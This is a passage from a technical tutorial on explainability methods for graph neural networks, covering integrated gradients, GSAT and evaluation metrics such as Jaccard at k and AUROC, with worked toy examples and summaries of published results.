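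When we integrate over node features, the weights stay at 1 and the features rise from 0 to their real values. The logit, now including the term for c's own feature, is 4·x_a + 8·x_c − 2. Node a scores 4 and the others score 0, although b and c belong to the rationale. Node c has the largest gradient, 8, but its feature equals its reference value, so the factor x_c − x′_c is 0. Node b scores 0 because its feature cannot reach c in exactly two steps and so has no effect on the output.

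Integrating over both at once means that x_a, m_ab and m_bc all rise together. Each of them scores 4/3. To compare the options on nodes, the table splits each edge's score equally between its two ends:

| Node | Node features | Edge weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column adds up to 4, so all of them satisfy completeness, and it cannot be used to tell which column is right. Only the scores that involve edge weights separate b and c from d. The scores over node features alone are tied for b, c and d, so their order in a ranking is arbitrary.

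Giving every node the feature 1 would not solve this. Node a would still score 4 and c would score 8, but b would stay at 0. A GIN usually has a self term, which would let b's own feature reach c and give b a nonzero score. But that score would reflect the content of b's own feature, and could be small or negative even if the prediction depended entirely on the message that b passes on from a.

Feature attribution misses structure because all the edges stay present from the reference input to the real input. The scores therefore divide up only the change in output that comes from the features. This matters most on datasets with planted motifs, where the nodes often have identical features and the label depends entirely on how they are connected.

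*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), the paper that introduced GraphMask, warns that integrated gradients on edge weights systematically underrates information that travels along many edges. While the weights are rising, every partly present edge weakens the signal that reaches the others. In the path example, a route of two edges adds 4 to the logit and each edge scores 2. If a single edge added the same amount, it would score 4, and if a route of four edges did, each edge would score only 1, even though deleting any one of these edges would remove the full 4.

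The scores also don't show how edges combine. A network with the logit 2·m_ab + 2·m_bc − 2 would give ab and bc the same scores, 2 each, but in that network each edge would add 2 to the logit whether or not the other was present. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not capture interactions between features.

On molecules, some researchers integrate over edge features, such as bond types, along with the node features. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark with 14 networks that detect patterns in molecules, uses this version. It differs from integrating over edge weights because GINE adds the bond's features to the neighbour's vector, so the network still receives that vector when the bond's features are set to 0. The scores can show that a double bond mattered, but they do not measure the effect of removing the connection.

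Even so, feature scores can expose a fault in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a molecular GNN and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms and pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed equally.

### From feature scores to node scores

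The simplest way to get a node's score is to add up its feature scores with their signs:

score(v) = Σ IG_(v,j), summed over the features j of node v

Groß and colleagues combine the contributions in their B-cos networks this way. A signed sum preserves completeness, so the node scores still add up to the change in the output. But a node whose features score +3 and −3 gets 0, the same as a node that has no effect. Adding absolute values would give 6 and distinguish the two nodes, but the scores would lose completeness and no longer separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it.

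A one-hot feature marks a category, such as an atom's type, with a single 1 in a list of zeros. With a zero vector as the reference input, only the entry with the 1 can have a non-zero score, so no other score can cancel it. Scores can cancel when nodes also have other features, such as charge or position.

Integrated gradients gives a negative score to a node that counts against the predicted class, so ranking by signed score puts that node below every irrelevant one, even if it belongs to the rationale. GNNExplainer tends to score both kinds of node near 0.

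### What an uninformative graph looks like

The usual reference input is zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains this choice by noting that a zero input gives an output of exactly zero if the network has no bias terms and its nonlinear functions map 0 to 0. The paper adds that the output is often close to zero even with biases, and calls the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary.

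In a GNN of this kind with sum aggregation and ReLU, multiplying all node features by t multiplies the output by t. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line, so integrated gradients over node features gives the same scores as multiplying each feature by its gradient at the real input.

The meaning of zero depends on the feature. In a black-and-white image, a value of 0 is a black pixel, which can occur in a real picture. For a one-hot atom type, a vector of zeros means an atom of no type, which never occurs in the data. Halfway between this vector and the one for carbon, the carbon entry is 0.5, which doesn't correspond to a real atom either. If the feature is a node's degree (its number of neighbours), a value of 0 means the node is isolated, even though its edges are still in the graph. Reducing edge weights to 0 instead removes all connections, and the GraphMask paper cautions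 that this changes the degree statistics on which a GNN may rely.

A feature value of zero can also be informative. Lundstrom and colleagues note that with a black image as the reference input, black pixels always score 0, even if the network uses them to recognise a blackbird. Node c has the same problem in the path example. Groß and colleagues turn images of digits into graphs, with patches of the image as nodes, and give each node both its brightness s and 1 − s. A black patch then has a non-zero feature, which can receive a non-zero score.

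For images, some researchers average the scores over many reference inputs drawn from the training data. This is difficult with graphs because two molecules may have different numbers of atoms and no natural way to match the atoms of one to those of the other. A user can keep the graph's edges and draw only the node features from the data, but this again leaves the structure fixed.

A reference input should also give a neutral prediction, but researchers disagree about what counts as neutral. *WOMBAT* justifies its zero vectors by noting that all its networks predict "no pattern" for them. The scores then explain why the network detected a pattern. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) instead aims for a probability of 0.5, and reaches it by training the network on the reference molecule. Each batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules,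 33 copies of the reference molecule labelled 1, and 33 copies labelled 0.

Zero features are a poor reference for the path network by the 0.5 standard, because they give a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12, but they are suitable by the other standard. Training the network to give a neutral output for them removes this problem, but the method then no longer explains the network exactly as its makers built it.

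### A systematic test in 2020

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, carried out an early systematic test of gradient methods on graphs. They compared integrated gradients with five other methods:

- multiplying the input by its gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages this product over noisy copies of the input
- CAM, which multiplies the activations of the last layer by the output weights
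- GradCAM, which multiplies the activations of intermediate layers by their gradients
- attention weights, for the one architecture that has them

GNNExplainer was not among them.

In four of the eight tasks, a network had to decide whether a molecule contained a benzene ring, or a combination of groups such as fluoride and carbonyl. These datasets had equal numbers of molecules for every combination of present and absent groups. In a fifth task, the network predicted a measure of solubility calculated by adding up a weight for each atom, so the right score for every atom was known. The other three tasks were BA-Shapes, BA-Community and Tree-Grid from the GNNExplainer paper.

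The four architectures were a graph convolutional network (GCN), a message-passing network that uses edge features (MPNN), a graph attention network (GAT) and Graph Nets, which also keeps a vector for the whole graph. For each combination of architecture, method and task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 configurations and averaged the results of the most accurate tenth, all of which had a predictive performance above 95%. On the classification tasks, they measured an explanation's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random node in the rationale scores above a random node outside it. If a molecule contained a group twice, they accepted an explanation that highlighted either copy or both.

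CAM and integrated gradients gave the most accurate explanations across tasks and architectures, and varied the least between configurations. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues recommend CAM with a GCN, and integrated gradients when CAM can't be used because the network's last layer isn't a global pooling operation. Explanations were generally best on the GCN, the simplest architecture, and highly variable on Graph Nets. Explanations also got worse late in training, even without overfitting, so two equally accurate networks can give explanations of different quality.

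The one exception to the ranking was on graphs with no information except their edges, where GradCAM did best. This fits the path example. If all nodes start with the same features, the input gives integrated gradients little basis for distinguishing them. After a layer or two, though, each node's vector reflects its surroundings, and GradCAM uses those later vectors.

In another experiment, they trained networks to detect one chemical group while a second group appeared alongside it more and more often in the training data. A good method should increasingly highlight both groups as the networks come to rely on both. CAM and integrated gradients did this consistently on the GCN and the MPNN. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because the explanations followed a change in what the networks had learned.

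The favourable results for integrated gradients depend on how the networks were trained. The reference input was a null graph, which had the same edges as the real graph but had every atom and bond marked "unspecified". To make the prediction for this input neutral, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues made null graphs from 20% of the positive examples, labelled them positive or negative at random, and added them to the training data. The results may not carry over to a network whose training data did not include its reference input.

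### Replacing the straight line with a path through the graph

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a straight line from zero features to the real ones makes no sense on a discrete graph. Their method, GB-IG, moves from node to node instead. To explain a prediction at a node, it starts from one of the nodes farthest away and follows every shortest path between the two. If several nodes are equally far, it chooses the one whose shortest paths have the highest entropy, a quantity computed from the degrees of the nodes along them. The score of feature j is

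GB-IG_j = Σ (1/|γ|) · Σ [X(γ_(i+1)) − X(γ_i)]_j · ∂F(X(γ_i), A)/∂x_j

The outer sum runs over the shortest paths γ, and the inner sum runs over the steps of each path. X(γ_i) is the feature vector of the path's i-th node, and A is the adjacency matrix.

One advantage is that every feature vector along the way belongs to a real node, so there are no half-atoms. But a step between two nodes with identical features contributes nothing. In the path example, the step from b to c would add 0, so this method would also attribute nothing to that connection.

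Simpson and colleagues prove only a path-wise version of completeness, in which the scores add up to the sum of the changes in output along all the shortest paths. Their proof leaves out the factor 1/|γ| that is in the definition.

They tested the method on four synthetic datasets with a three-layer GCN. The motif was a house or a circle, and neighbouring nodes tended to be either alike (homophily +1) or unlike (homophily −1). They scaled each method's scores to between 0 and 1, and counted every node above 0.8 as part of the explanation. The Jaccard index divides the number of nodes that the explanation and the rationale share by the number that belong to either:

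| Motif | Homophily | Zero reference | Uniform random reference | Gaussian reference | GB-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | +1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.105 |
| House | −1 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.105 |
| Circle | +1 | 0.006 | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.215 |
| Circle | −1 | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.229 |

GB-IG did much better than ordinary integrated gradients on all four, but its best score was only 0.229. GB-IG selected 17–19% of the nodes and the zero-reference version selected 16–18%, so the advantage does not come from selecting many more nodes.

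The scores for ordinary integrated gradients are so low that the set-up probably contributed. The Gaussian reference is the real input plus random noise. By completeness, its scores add up to the change in the model's output caused by the noise, so they carry little information about the prediction. The scaling may have hurt the other versions. If it maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and the scores run from −9 to 1, then an irrelevant node with a score of 0 becomes 0.9 and counts as important.

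The fidelity results fit this suspicion. Fidelity is the drop in the predicted probability after the important nodes' features are set to 0. With a zero reference, it was negative on all four datasets, so removing the supposedly important nodes raised the predicted probability. On three citation networks without known rationales, GB-IG had the highest fidelity on two, and the Gaussian version was slightly ahead on the third. No difference in probability was larger than about 0.08.

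These results do not contradict the 2020 test, because that test ranked nodes without a threshold and trained the networks on the reference input. Simpson and colleagues also did not test integration over edge weights, the more obvious way to include the graph's structure. Groß and colleagues also used node features with a zero reference when they compared integrated gradients with GNNExplainer and GSAT.

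## GSAT: a network trained to select its own subgraph

GNNExplainer and integrated gradients both explain a network that has already been trained. GSAT is a network that drops edges at random before it classifies a graph. It learns a separate probability of keeping each edge, and these probabilities are the explanation. During training, a penalty pulls them all towards a common value, usually 0.7. Dropping an edge that determines the label often causes a wrong prediction, so training raises the probability of that edge and leaves irrelevant edges near 0.7.

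### The graph information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues wanted to restrict what the classifier uses without assuming that the rationale is small or connected. They therefore limit information instead of size. For a subgraph G_S of a graph G with true label Y, the goal is to

maximise I(G_S; Y) subject to I(G_S; G) ≤ γ

The first quantity measures how much the subgraph reveals about the label, and the second how much it reveals about the graph it came from. Moving the constraint into the objective gives a quantity to minimise, in which β sets the price of information:

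−I(G_S; Y) + β·I(G_S; G)

The second term equals β times H(G_S) − H(G_S | G), so a network can reduce it by lowering H(G_S) or raising H(G_S | G). IB-subgraph, an earlier method with the same objective, always picks the same subgraph from a given graph, so its H(G_S | G) is 0 and it can only lower H(G_S). This favours small subgraphs because there are fewer of them. GSAT mainly raises H(G_S | G) by making the selection random. Training GSAT for 100 passes through a dataset of molecules took about 15 minutes, compared with about 150 hours for IB-subgraph.

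### Two bounds and a loss

Neither mutual information is practical to compute. The first requires the true probability of each label given each subgraph, and the second requires the frequency of each subgraph across all possible graphs. Miao and colleagues replace both with bounds.

For the first, a classifier P_θ(Y | G_S) stands in for the true probability:

I(G_S; Y) ≥ E[log P_θ(Y | G_S)] + H(Y)

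The two sides differ by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the classifier's, which cannot be negative. H(Y) is constant, so maximising this bound means minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

For the second, a freely chosen distribution Q stands in for the true frequencies of subgraphs:

I(G_S; G) ≤ E[KL(P_φ(G_S | G) ‖ Q(G_S))]

Here P_φ(G_S | G) is the distribution of subgraphs that the network draws from G. To define Q, Miao and colleagues discard all the edges of a graph and then connect each pair of nodes with the same probability r. GSAT also draws each edge independently, so the divergence splits into one term per edge. If p_e is the probability of keeping edge e, the loss for a graph with label y is

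L = −log P_θ(y | G_S) + β·Σ [p_e·log(p_e/r) + (1 − p_e)·log((1 − p_e)/(1 − r))]

plus a constant for the pairs of nodes that share no edge. Each term in the sum is 0 when p_e equals r and grows as p_e moves away in either direction. Unlike the step in GNNExplainer's derivation that relies on Jensen's inequality, neither bound assumes anything about the shape of the network's output.

### One training step

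GSAT uses the same GNN twice in each step:

1. The GNN runs on the complete graph and produces a vector for every node.
2. For each edge, a small MLP takes the vectors of the two end nodes, and a sigmoid turns its output into the probability p_e.
3. GSAT draws a weight α_e for each edge, which should be 1 with probability p_e and 0 otherwise.
4. The GNN runs again with each message scaled by α_e, and a final layer predicts the label.
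5. Gradient descent on L updates the GNN, the MLP and the final layer together.

The third step needs a trick, because a draw that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. GSAT uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which replaces the jump with a smooth function of p_e and some noise. In GOOD, a benchmark for graph networks on data unlike their training data, the implementation of GSAT computes

α = σ((log[p/(1 − p)] + log[u/(1 − u)]) / τ)

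where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is a temperature. At low temperatures, α is almost always close to 0 or 1. GSAT sets τ to 1, which gives much softer values. If p is 0.7, a draw of u = 0.1 gives α = 0.21, u = 0.5 gives 0.70, and u = 0.9 gives 0.95. The weight still exceeds 0.5 in exactly 70% of draws, but the classifier mostly trains on edges of fractional strength. At test time, the code leaves out the noise and uses p itself as the weight.

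The published code also differs from the formula by using the sampled α in the penalty instead of p. Miao, Liu and Li write in the code's documentation that they found this can make the results less sensitive to the settings, although p can perform just as well. In November 2022, after the paper had come out, they fixed a bug in the code that averages the weights of an undirected edge's two directions.

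### The path example

Suppose GSAT explains the path a–b–c–d, with r = 0.7 and β = 1/3 because there are three edges. To keep the arithmetic simple, the network's other parameters stay fixed and each draw is exactly 0 or 1. The network gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 if both ab and bc are present, for a loss of 0.127, and a probability of 0.12 otherwise, for a loss of 2.127. If ab and bc have the same probability, the average costs are:

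| Probability of ab and of bc | Chance that both are present | Classification loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.147 | 0 | 1.147 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.847 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 0.365 |

Raising both probabilities lowers the classification loss far more than it raises the penalty. The exact minimum is at 0.999. The edge cd has no effect on the prediction, so only the penalty affects its probability, which stays at 0.7.

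GNNExplainer can drop both edges, ab and bc, if they start with low weights, but GSAT's penalty pushes low probabilities up towards 0.7. In this example GSAT's loss has only one minimum, so both probabilities rise to 0.999 from any starting point.

The final scores are 0.999 for ab and bc and 0.7 for cd. A threshold of 0.5 would select the whole graph, so the explanation is a ranking of edges rather than a subgraph. Miao and colleagues recommend taking as many of the top-ranked edges as the user wants. In their figures, they rescale the scores so that the lowest in each graph becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The path would then show ab and bc at full strength and cd as absent. But rescaling would also stretch scores between 0.70 and 0.72 over the whole range, so edges with almost equal scores would look very different.

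### Why the target is 0.7

GNNExplainer's size penalty favours small masks, which corresponds to a target of 0. GSAT can use a target of 0.7 because it only has to make irrelevant edges clearly less certain to be kept than important ones, not make the subgraph small.

A much lower target makes learning harder because the classifier rarely receives a complete motif. If each edge of a five-node cycle survives with probability 0.7, the whole cycle survives 17% of the time. At an edge probability of 0.1, it survives once in 100,000 draws. For the path, setting r to 0.05 also gives the loss a second minimum, where ab and bc both stay near 0.08. The loss there is 2.12, only slightly higher than the 2.09 at the minimum that keeps both edges, so training could easily stop there.

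Miao and colleagues start r at 0.9 and lower it by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the training data) to a final value of 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and MUTAG and 0.7 for the other datasets. At 0.9, the five-node cycle stays intact 59% of the time, which lets the classifier learn the motif before the noise increases.

GSAT sets β to 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of edges, so the penalty is an average over edges. Raising a single edge's probability therefore adds less to the loss in larger graphs. Raising it from 0.7 to 1 adds 0.119 on the three-edge path, but only 0.0036 on a graph with 100 edges. In a large graph, even an edge that helps the classifier only slightly is worth raising.

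Users can tune r and the weight of the penalty using prediction accuracy, so they don't need a known rationale. The documentation suggests trying 0.5 and 0.7 for r, and 1, 0.1 or 0.01 for the weight.

### Scores for nodes

For molecules and for MNIST-75sp, a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, Miao and colleagues found it better to score nodes. The MLP then takes one node's vector and outputs a probability p_v. GSAT draws a weight for each node and multiplies the weights of the two end nodes to get the weight of an edge:

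α_uv = α_u·α_v

This makes it easy to compare the explanation with a rationale made of atoms or image patches. However, an edge between two important nodes always gets a high weight, so this version cannot mark such an edge as irrelevant. It also removes more of the graph, since an edge between two nodes at 0.7 has an average weight of 0.49.

### Accuracy and fine-tuning

With GIN as its backbone, GSAT predicted about as well as plain GIN, although inherently interpretable models are often criticized for sacrificing accuracy. Its accuracy was 96.2% on MNIST-75sp, against 95.7% for plain GIN, and 83.0% against 82.7% on a dataset of sentences. On molecules that may inhibit HIV, GSAT had an AUROC of 0.765 and GIN 0.767.

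GSAT can also start from a trained GNN. This version, GSAT*, copies the trained parameters into the shared GNN and continues training with the GSAT loss. Miao and colleagues report that fine-tuning almost never harms the original accuracy and often gives better explanations than training from scratch. The gains were largest on Spurious-Motif, a dataset with three classes. Each motif is attached to a particular base graph with probability b in the training set, and to a random one in the test set. With GIN and b = 0.9, explanation AUROC rose from 0.720 for GSAT to 0.836 for GSAT*, but prediction accuracy fell from 44.2% to 39.7%, about the same as plain GIN's 38.6%. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT* gave slightly worse explanations than GSAT.

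Because fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, GSAT* explains the new version of the network and not the one it started from.

### Removing one part at a time

Miao and colleagues tested which parts of GSAT matter by removing the sampling, the penalty or both. Without sampling, each edge's weight is simply p_e. They ran these tests on Spurious-Motif with GIN, where guessing gives an accuracy of 33%:

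| Version | AUROC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.798 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 51.9% | 49.1% | 44.2% |
| No penalty (β = 0) | 0.660 | 0.659 | 0.663 | 46.0% | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| No sampling | 0.596 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 40.3% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| Neither | 0.634 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 43.4% | 45.9% | 42.3% |
| Plain GIN | – | – | – | 39.9% | 39.0% | 38.6% |

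The full method gave the best explanations at every level of b, scoring between 0.05 and 0.14 higher than the version without the penalty. Accuracy, however, was slightly higher without the penalty at b = 0.7 and 5.6 points higher at b = 0.9, although the paper describes a significant drop in performance without it. These differences in accuracy are uncertain because the standard deviations over ten runs were between three and seven points.

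Using the penalty without sampling gave the worst explanations, worse even than using neither. The path example suggests why. If every edge has a fixed weight of 0.7, the network can compensate by multiplying by 2/0.7 instead of 2 in each layer. Its predictions are then unchanged and the penalty is 0, so raising the weights of ab and bc would not reduce the loss. When edges are sampled, rescaling cannot recover one that has been dropped.

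Miao and colleagues repeated the test with PNA, a backbone that combines several kinds of aggregation. At b = 0.5, removing the sampling lowered the AUROC only from 0.833 to 0.797, but accuracy fell from 68.7% to 51.9%. The full method again had the best explanations, but its accuracy was below that of plain PNA at b = 0.7 (64.4% against 66.4%) and b = 0.9 (57.0% against 61.4%). GSAT's accuracy gain with GIN on this dataset therefore does not extend to every backbone.

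GSAT's own penalty gave consistently better results than an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights, like the size penalty in GNNExplainer. The ℓ1 penalty was tested at strengths from 0.00001 to 1. The best values of r were mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, and values near 0 often gave worse or more variable explanations.

### What the theorem requires

Suppose every graph contains a subgraph G* that determines the label through Y = f(G*) + ε, where f is invertible and the noise ε does not depend on the graph. Theorem 4.1 in Miao and colleagues' paper states that G* then maximises I(G_S; Y) − β·I(G_S; G) for any β from 0 to 1. A network that reached this optimum would ignore anything that just happens to accompany the label in the training data.

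The proof rewrites the objective as

(1 − β)·I(Y; G) − (1 − β)·I(G; Y | G_S) − β·I(G; G_S | Y)

The first term does not depend on the choice of subgraph. The other two subtract quantities that are never negative, so a subgraph that makes both quantities 0 must be optimal. I(G; Y | G_S) is 0 if the rest of the graph adds no information about the label once the subgraph is known, which is what it means for G* to determine the label. I(G; G_S | Y) is 0 only if the label also determines the subgraph, which is why the theorem requires f to be invertible.

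Many datasets break this second condition. In MUTAG, both NO2 and NH2 count as the rationale for the same label. In a simplified version, half the molecules cause mutations, half of those contain NO2 and the other half NH2, and no other molecule contains nitrogen. Selecting the whole group scores 0.69 − 1.04β, because it reveals which group is present. Selecting only the nitrogen atom scores 0.69 − 0.69β, which is higher for any positive β. The optimum is therefore a fragment that both groups share, not the rationale that chemists marked.

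Label noise can also make selecting nothing better than selecting the motif, even if f is invertible. Suppose two motifs are equally common and random errors flip 10% of the labels (which amounts to adding noise modulo 2). Selecting the motif scores 0.37 − 0.69β and selecting nothing scores 0, so selecting nothing is better when β is above 0.53. The proof does not account for this because it treats the noise as known when it recovers the subgraph from the label.

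The theorem also concerns the ideal objective, whereas GSAT minimises an upper bound on it. At the minimum of GSAT's loss, irrelevant edges remain in the graph about 70% of the time, and 70% of a base graph's edges may well be enough to recognise it. The accuracy on Spurious-Motif suggests that some information about the base graph does remain. With GIN, GSAT's accuracy falls as b rises, but a network that had learned to use only the motif should do about equally well at all three levels of b, since the test graphs always pair motifs and base graphs at random.

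With a different backbone it was steady at 53.3%, 56.5% and 53.1%. Three methods designed to ignore misleading correlations (IRM, V-REx and DIR) scored between 35% and 46% on the same backbone. GSAT can therefore make a network rely less on such correlations, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that explanations from self-explaining GNNs, the wider family that includes GSAT, can even be unrelated to how the network infers the label.

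### Sampled graphs and the average graph

GSAT trains on random draws but predicts, at test time, from a single graph in which each edge has weight p. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, argue that this substitution makes explanations worse. If p really is the probability that an edge belongs to the subgraph, the right prediction is the average over all possible subgraphs:

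F(p) = Σ f(S)·Π p_e·Π (1 − p_e), summed over all subgraphs S

The first product runs over the edges in S and the second over the edges left out. As with GNNExplainer's loss, running the classifier f once on the average graph generally gives a different result. Chen and colleagues prove this for any linear GNN that applies the edge weights in more than one layer.

For the path, the logit's main term, 4·m_ab·m_bc·x_a, uses each edge once, so averaging the logit over the draws gives the same result as using the average weights. If c also had feature 1, the logit would include the term 4·(m_bc² + m_cd²), which squares the weights. If each weight is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, its average square is 0.7, but the square of its average is 0.49. This term would therefore add an average of 5.6 to the logit over the sampled graphs, but only 3.92 with the average weights.

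To test whether this matters in practice, Chen and colleagues replaced GSAT's edge weights with random ones with a similar mean and spread, and measured how much the predictions changed. If the selected subgraph drives the prediction, randomizing the weights should change it a lot. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's predictions changed a third to a half as much as predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

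They propose two alternatives. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one layer and leaves the complete graph in the others, which removes the squared terms. GMT-sam draws many subgraphs made of whole edges and averages the predictions. Afterwards it freezes the part that selects edges and trains a new classifier on its output. They also ran GSAT again themselves. On Spurious-Motif with GIN, the AUROC of the explanations was:

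| b | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| 0.7 | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.847 |
| 0.9 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.735 |

Both alternatives improve on GSAT at every level. The entropy of GMT-sam's edge scores was almost the same as GSAT's, so its improvement did not come from concentrating on fewer edges. GMT-sam comes closer to the correct average as the number of samples grows. The theory does not fully explain GMT-lin's results, because GMT-lin matches that average only if the classifier is linear, which GIN is not, yet it was still clearly better than GSAT at b = 0.9.

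Most of the gain in accuracy came from the new classifier. At b = 0.5, retraining raised GMT-sam's accuracy from 46.9%, slightly below GSAT's 47.5%, to 60.1%. Retraining a classifier on GSAT's selection gave 46.5%, which was no improvement. This suggests that GMT-sam had selected better edges but its original classifier had not made full use of them.

GSAT's results can also vary between studies. When Chen and colleagues reran it at b = 0.9, they obtained an AUROC of 0.653, whereas Miao and colleagues had reported 0.720. The two studies agree closely on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG.

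### Different seeds, different explanations

Joint training does not remove the dependence on random seeds that Miao and colleagues criticised in post-hoc methods. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that models like GSAT also give inconsistent explanations when trained from different seeds. They trace this to redundancy. If the penalty on the explanation is weak, a network can give high scores to edges it does not need, and these edges vary between training runs.

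GSAT's settings allow considerable redundancy in its explanations. It does not limit the size of an explanation, and on a graph with 100 edges, an unnecessary edge adds almost nothing to the penalty. A stronger penalty might reduce redundancy, but Tai and colleagues conclude that it is hard to eliminate. They recommend an ensemble, which combines the explanations of several trained models. Because the combined explanation does not come from a single model, it is less useful for auditing a particular network.

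Even a single trained model can score the same edges differently when it is run on its own explanation. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026), Tai, Zhong and colleagues fed a model's weighted graph back into the same model and compared the second set of scores with the first. They tested GSAT and SMGNN, a similar model that penalises the size of the explanation, on four datasets. The scores of edges in the known rationale stayed fairly stable, and most of the change was in the other edges.

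They then added a training stage that penalises the difference between the two sets of scores, and report that the explanations became more stable and matched the rationale better. The extra stage works only because the model must still predict the label. Without that requirement, a model could give every edge in every graph a score of 0.7, which would be perfectly consistent but explain nothing.

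A later paper by the same group, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), investigates the cause. GSAT computes an edge's score from the vectors of its end nodes, and those vectors depend on messages from the surrounding edges, so weakening those edges changes the score. The paper proposes that a trained model has a stable signal for some edges, which fixes their scores at high or low values, and no such signal for the rest, whose scores change with the surrounding edges.

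In support, they show that an edge's score tends to change more when the scores of neighbouring edges change more. With weak penalties, this link is stronger among edges outside the rationale. The evidence is indirect, because neighbouring edges share a node whose vector enters both scores, so some correlation would exist anyway. The experiment, which used SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, also shows why strengthening the penalty is a poor way to reduce redundancy. Accuracy was around 95–97% with weak penalties, but fell to about 93% at a strength of 0.5 and 81% at 1, by which point even the motif's edges had lost their stable scores.

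Their remedy, Self-Denoising, needs no further training. It runs the model a second time on its own explanation and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − η·|m₁ − m₂|)·m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the first and second scores, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η at 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends at 0.45, below an edge that stays at 0.8. Tai and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved explanations, added about 4–6% to the computation, and can be combined with an ensemble.

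## Scoring an explanation: Jaccard at k and AUROC

Researchers test an explanation by comparing its scores with a known rationale and summarizing the match as one number. Groß and colleagues report two such numbers, Jaccard at k and AUROC, both computed on nodes. Jaccard at k depends only on which nodes rank in the top k, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking, so one explanation can score higher than another on one metric and lower on the other.

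### Turning edge scores into node scores

To compare GNNExplainer or GSAT on nodes, researchers must combine the scores of each node's edges by taking their mean, maximum or sum. They often do not report which rule they used. Groß and colleagues, for example, do not, but their GSAT settings list an MLP that takes the vectors of an edge's two end nodes, so GSAT scored edges and must have needed a rule.

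The choice can change the ranking, as three made-up nodes show:

| Node | Scores of its edges | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the motif | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Outside, with one high edge | 0.95, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Outside, with many weak edges | six at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The motif node comes first only if we take the mean. The sum favours nodes with many edges, which is a particular problem for GSAT because its irrelevant edges stay near 0.7. A background node with four such edges totals 2.8, while a cycle node with two edges at 1 totals only 2. The maximum works better for GSAT, but with GNNExplainer a single irrelevant edge with a score near 1 puts both its endpoints near the top. The mean, in turn, can be too low for a rationale node with many irrelevant edges. If the node has two edges at 1 and four irrelevant edges at 0, its mean is only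 0.33.

For integrated gradients over edge weights, the sum has the advantage of preserving completeness, provided each edge gives half its score to each end.

GSAT can also score nodes from the start, which avoids the conversion. The implementation in GOOD has a setting that switches between the two versions. Node results for GSAT in two papers may therefore come from different models.

### Jaccard at k

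Let R be the rationale and S_k the k nodes with the highest scores. Then

Jaccard at k = |S_k ∩ R| / |S_k ∪ R|, with k = |R|

Both sets contain k nodes. If they share h nodes, their union contains 2k − h, so the score is h/(2k − h). For a rationale of five nodes, only six values are possible:

| Hits (h) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1 |

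If an explanation selects five nodes and four of them belong to a five-node rationale, its precision (the share of selected nodes that belong to the rationale) and recall (the share of the rationale that it selects) are both 0.8. Its Jaccard score is only 0.67, because the one wrong node lowers the score by a third. All three measures are equally correct, but the Jaccard score makes the same explanation look worse than precision does.

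When averaged over graphs, Jaccard at k gives slightly higher scores to methods whose number of hits varies from graph to graph. A method that finds four nodes in each of two graphs averages 0.67, while one that finds five in the first and three in the second averages 0.71, although both find eight in total.

### AUROC and the order of pairs

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one node inside the rationale and one outside it, in which the rationale node has the higher score. If V is the set of all nodes and s_u is the score of node u, then

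AUROC = (1 / (|R|·|V∖R|)) · Σ 1[s_u > s_v], summed over u in R and v outside R

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of rationale nodes above the threshold against the share of other nodes above it. Without ties, the area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

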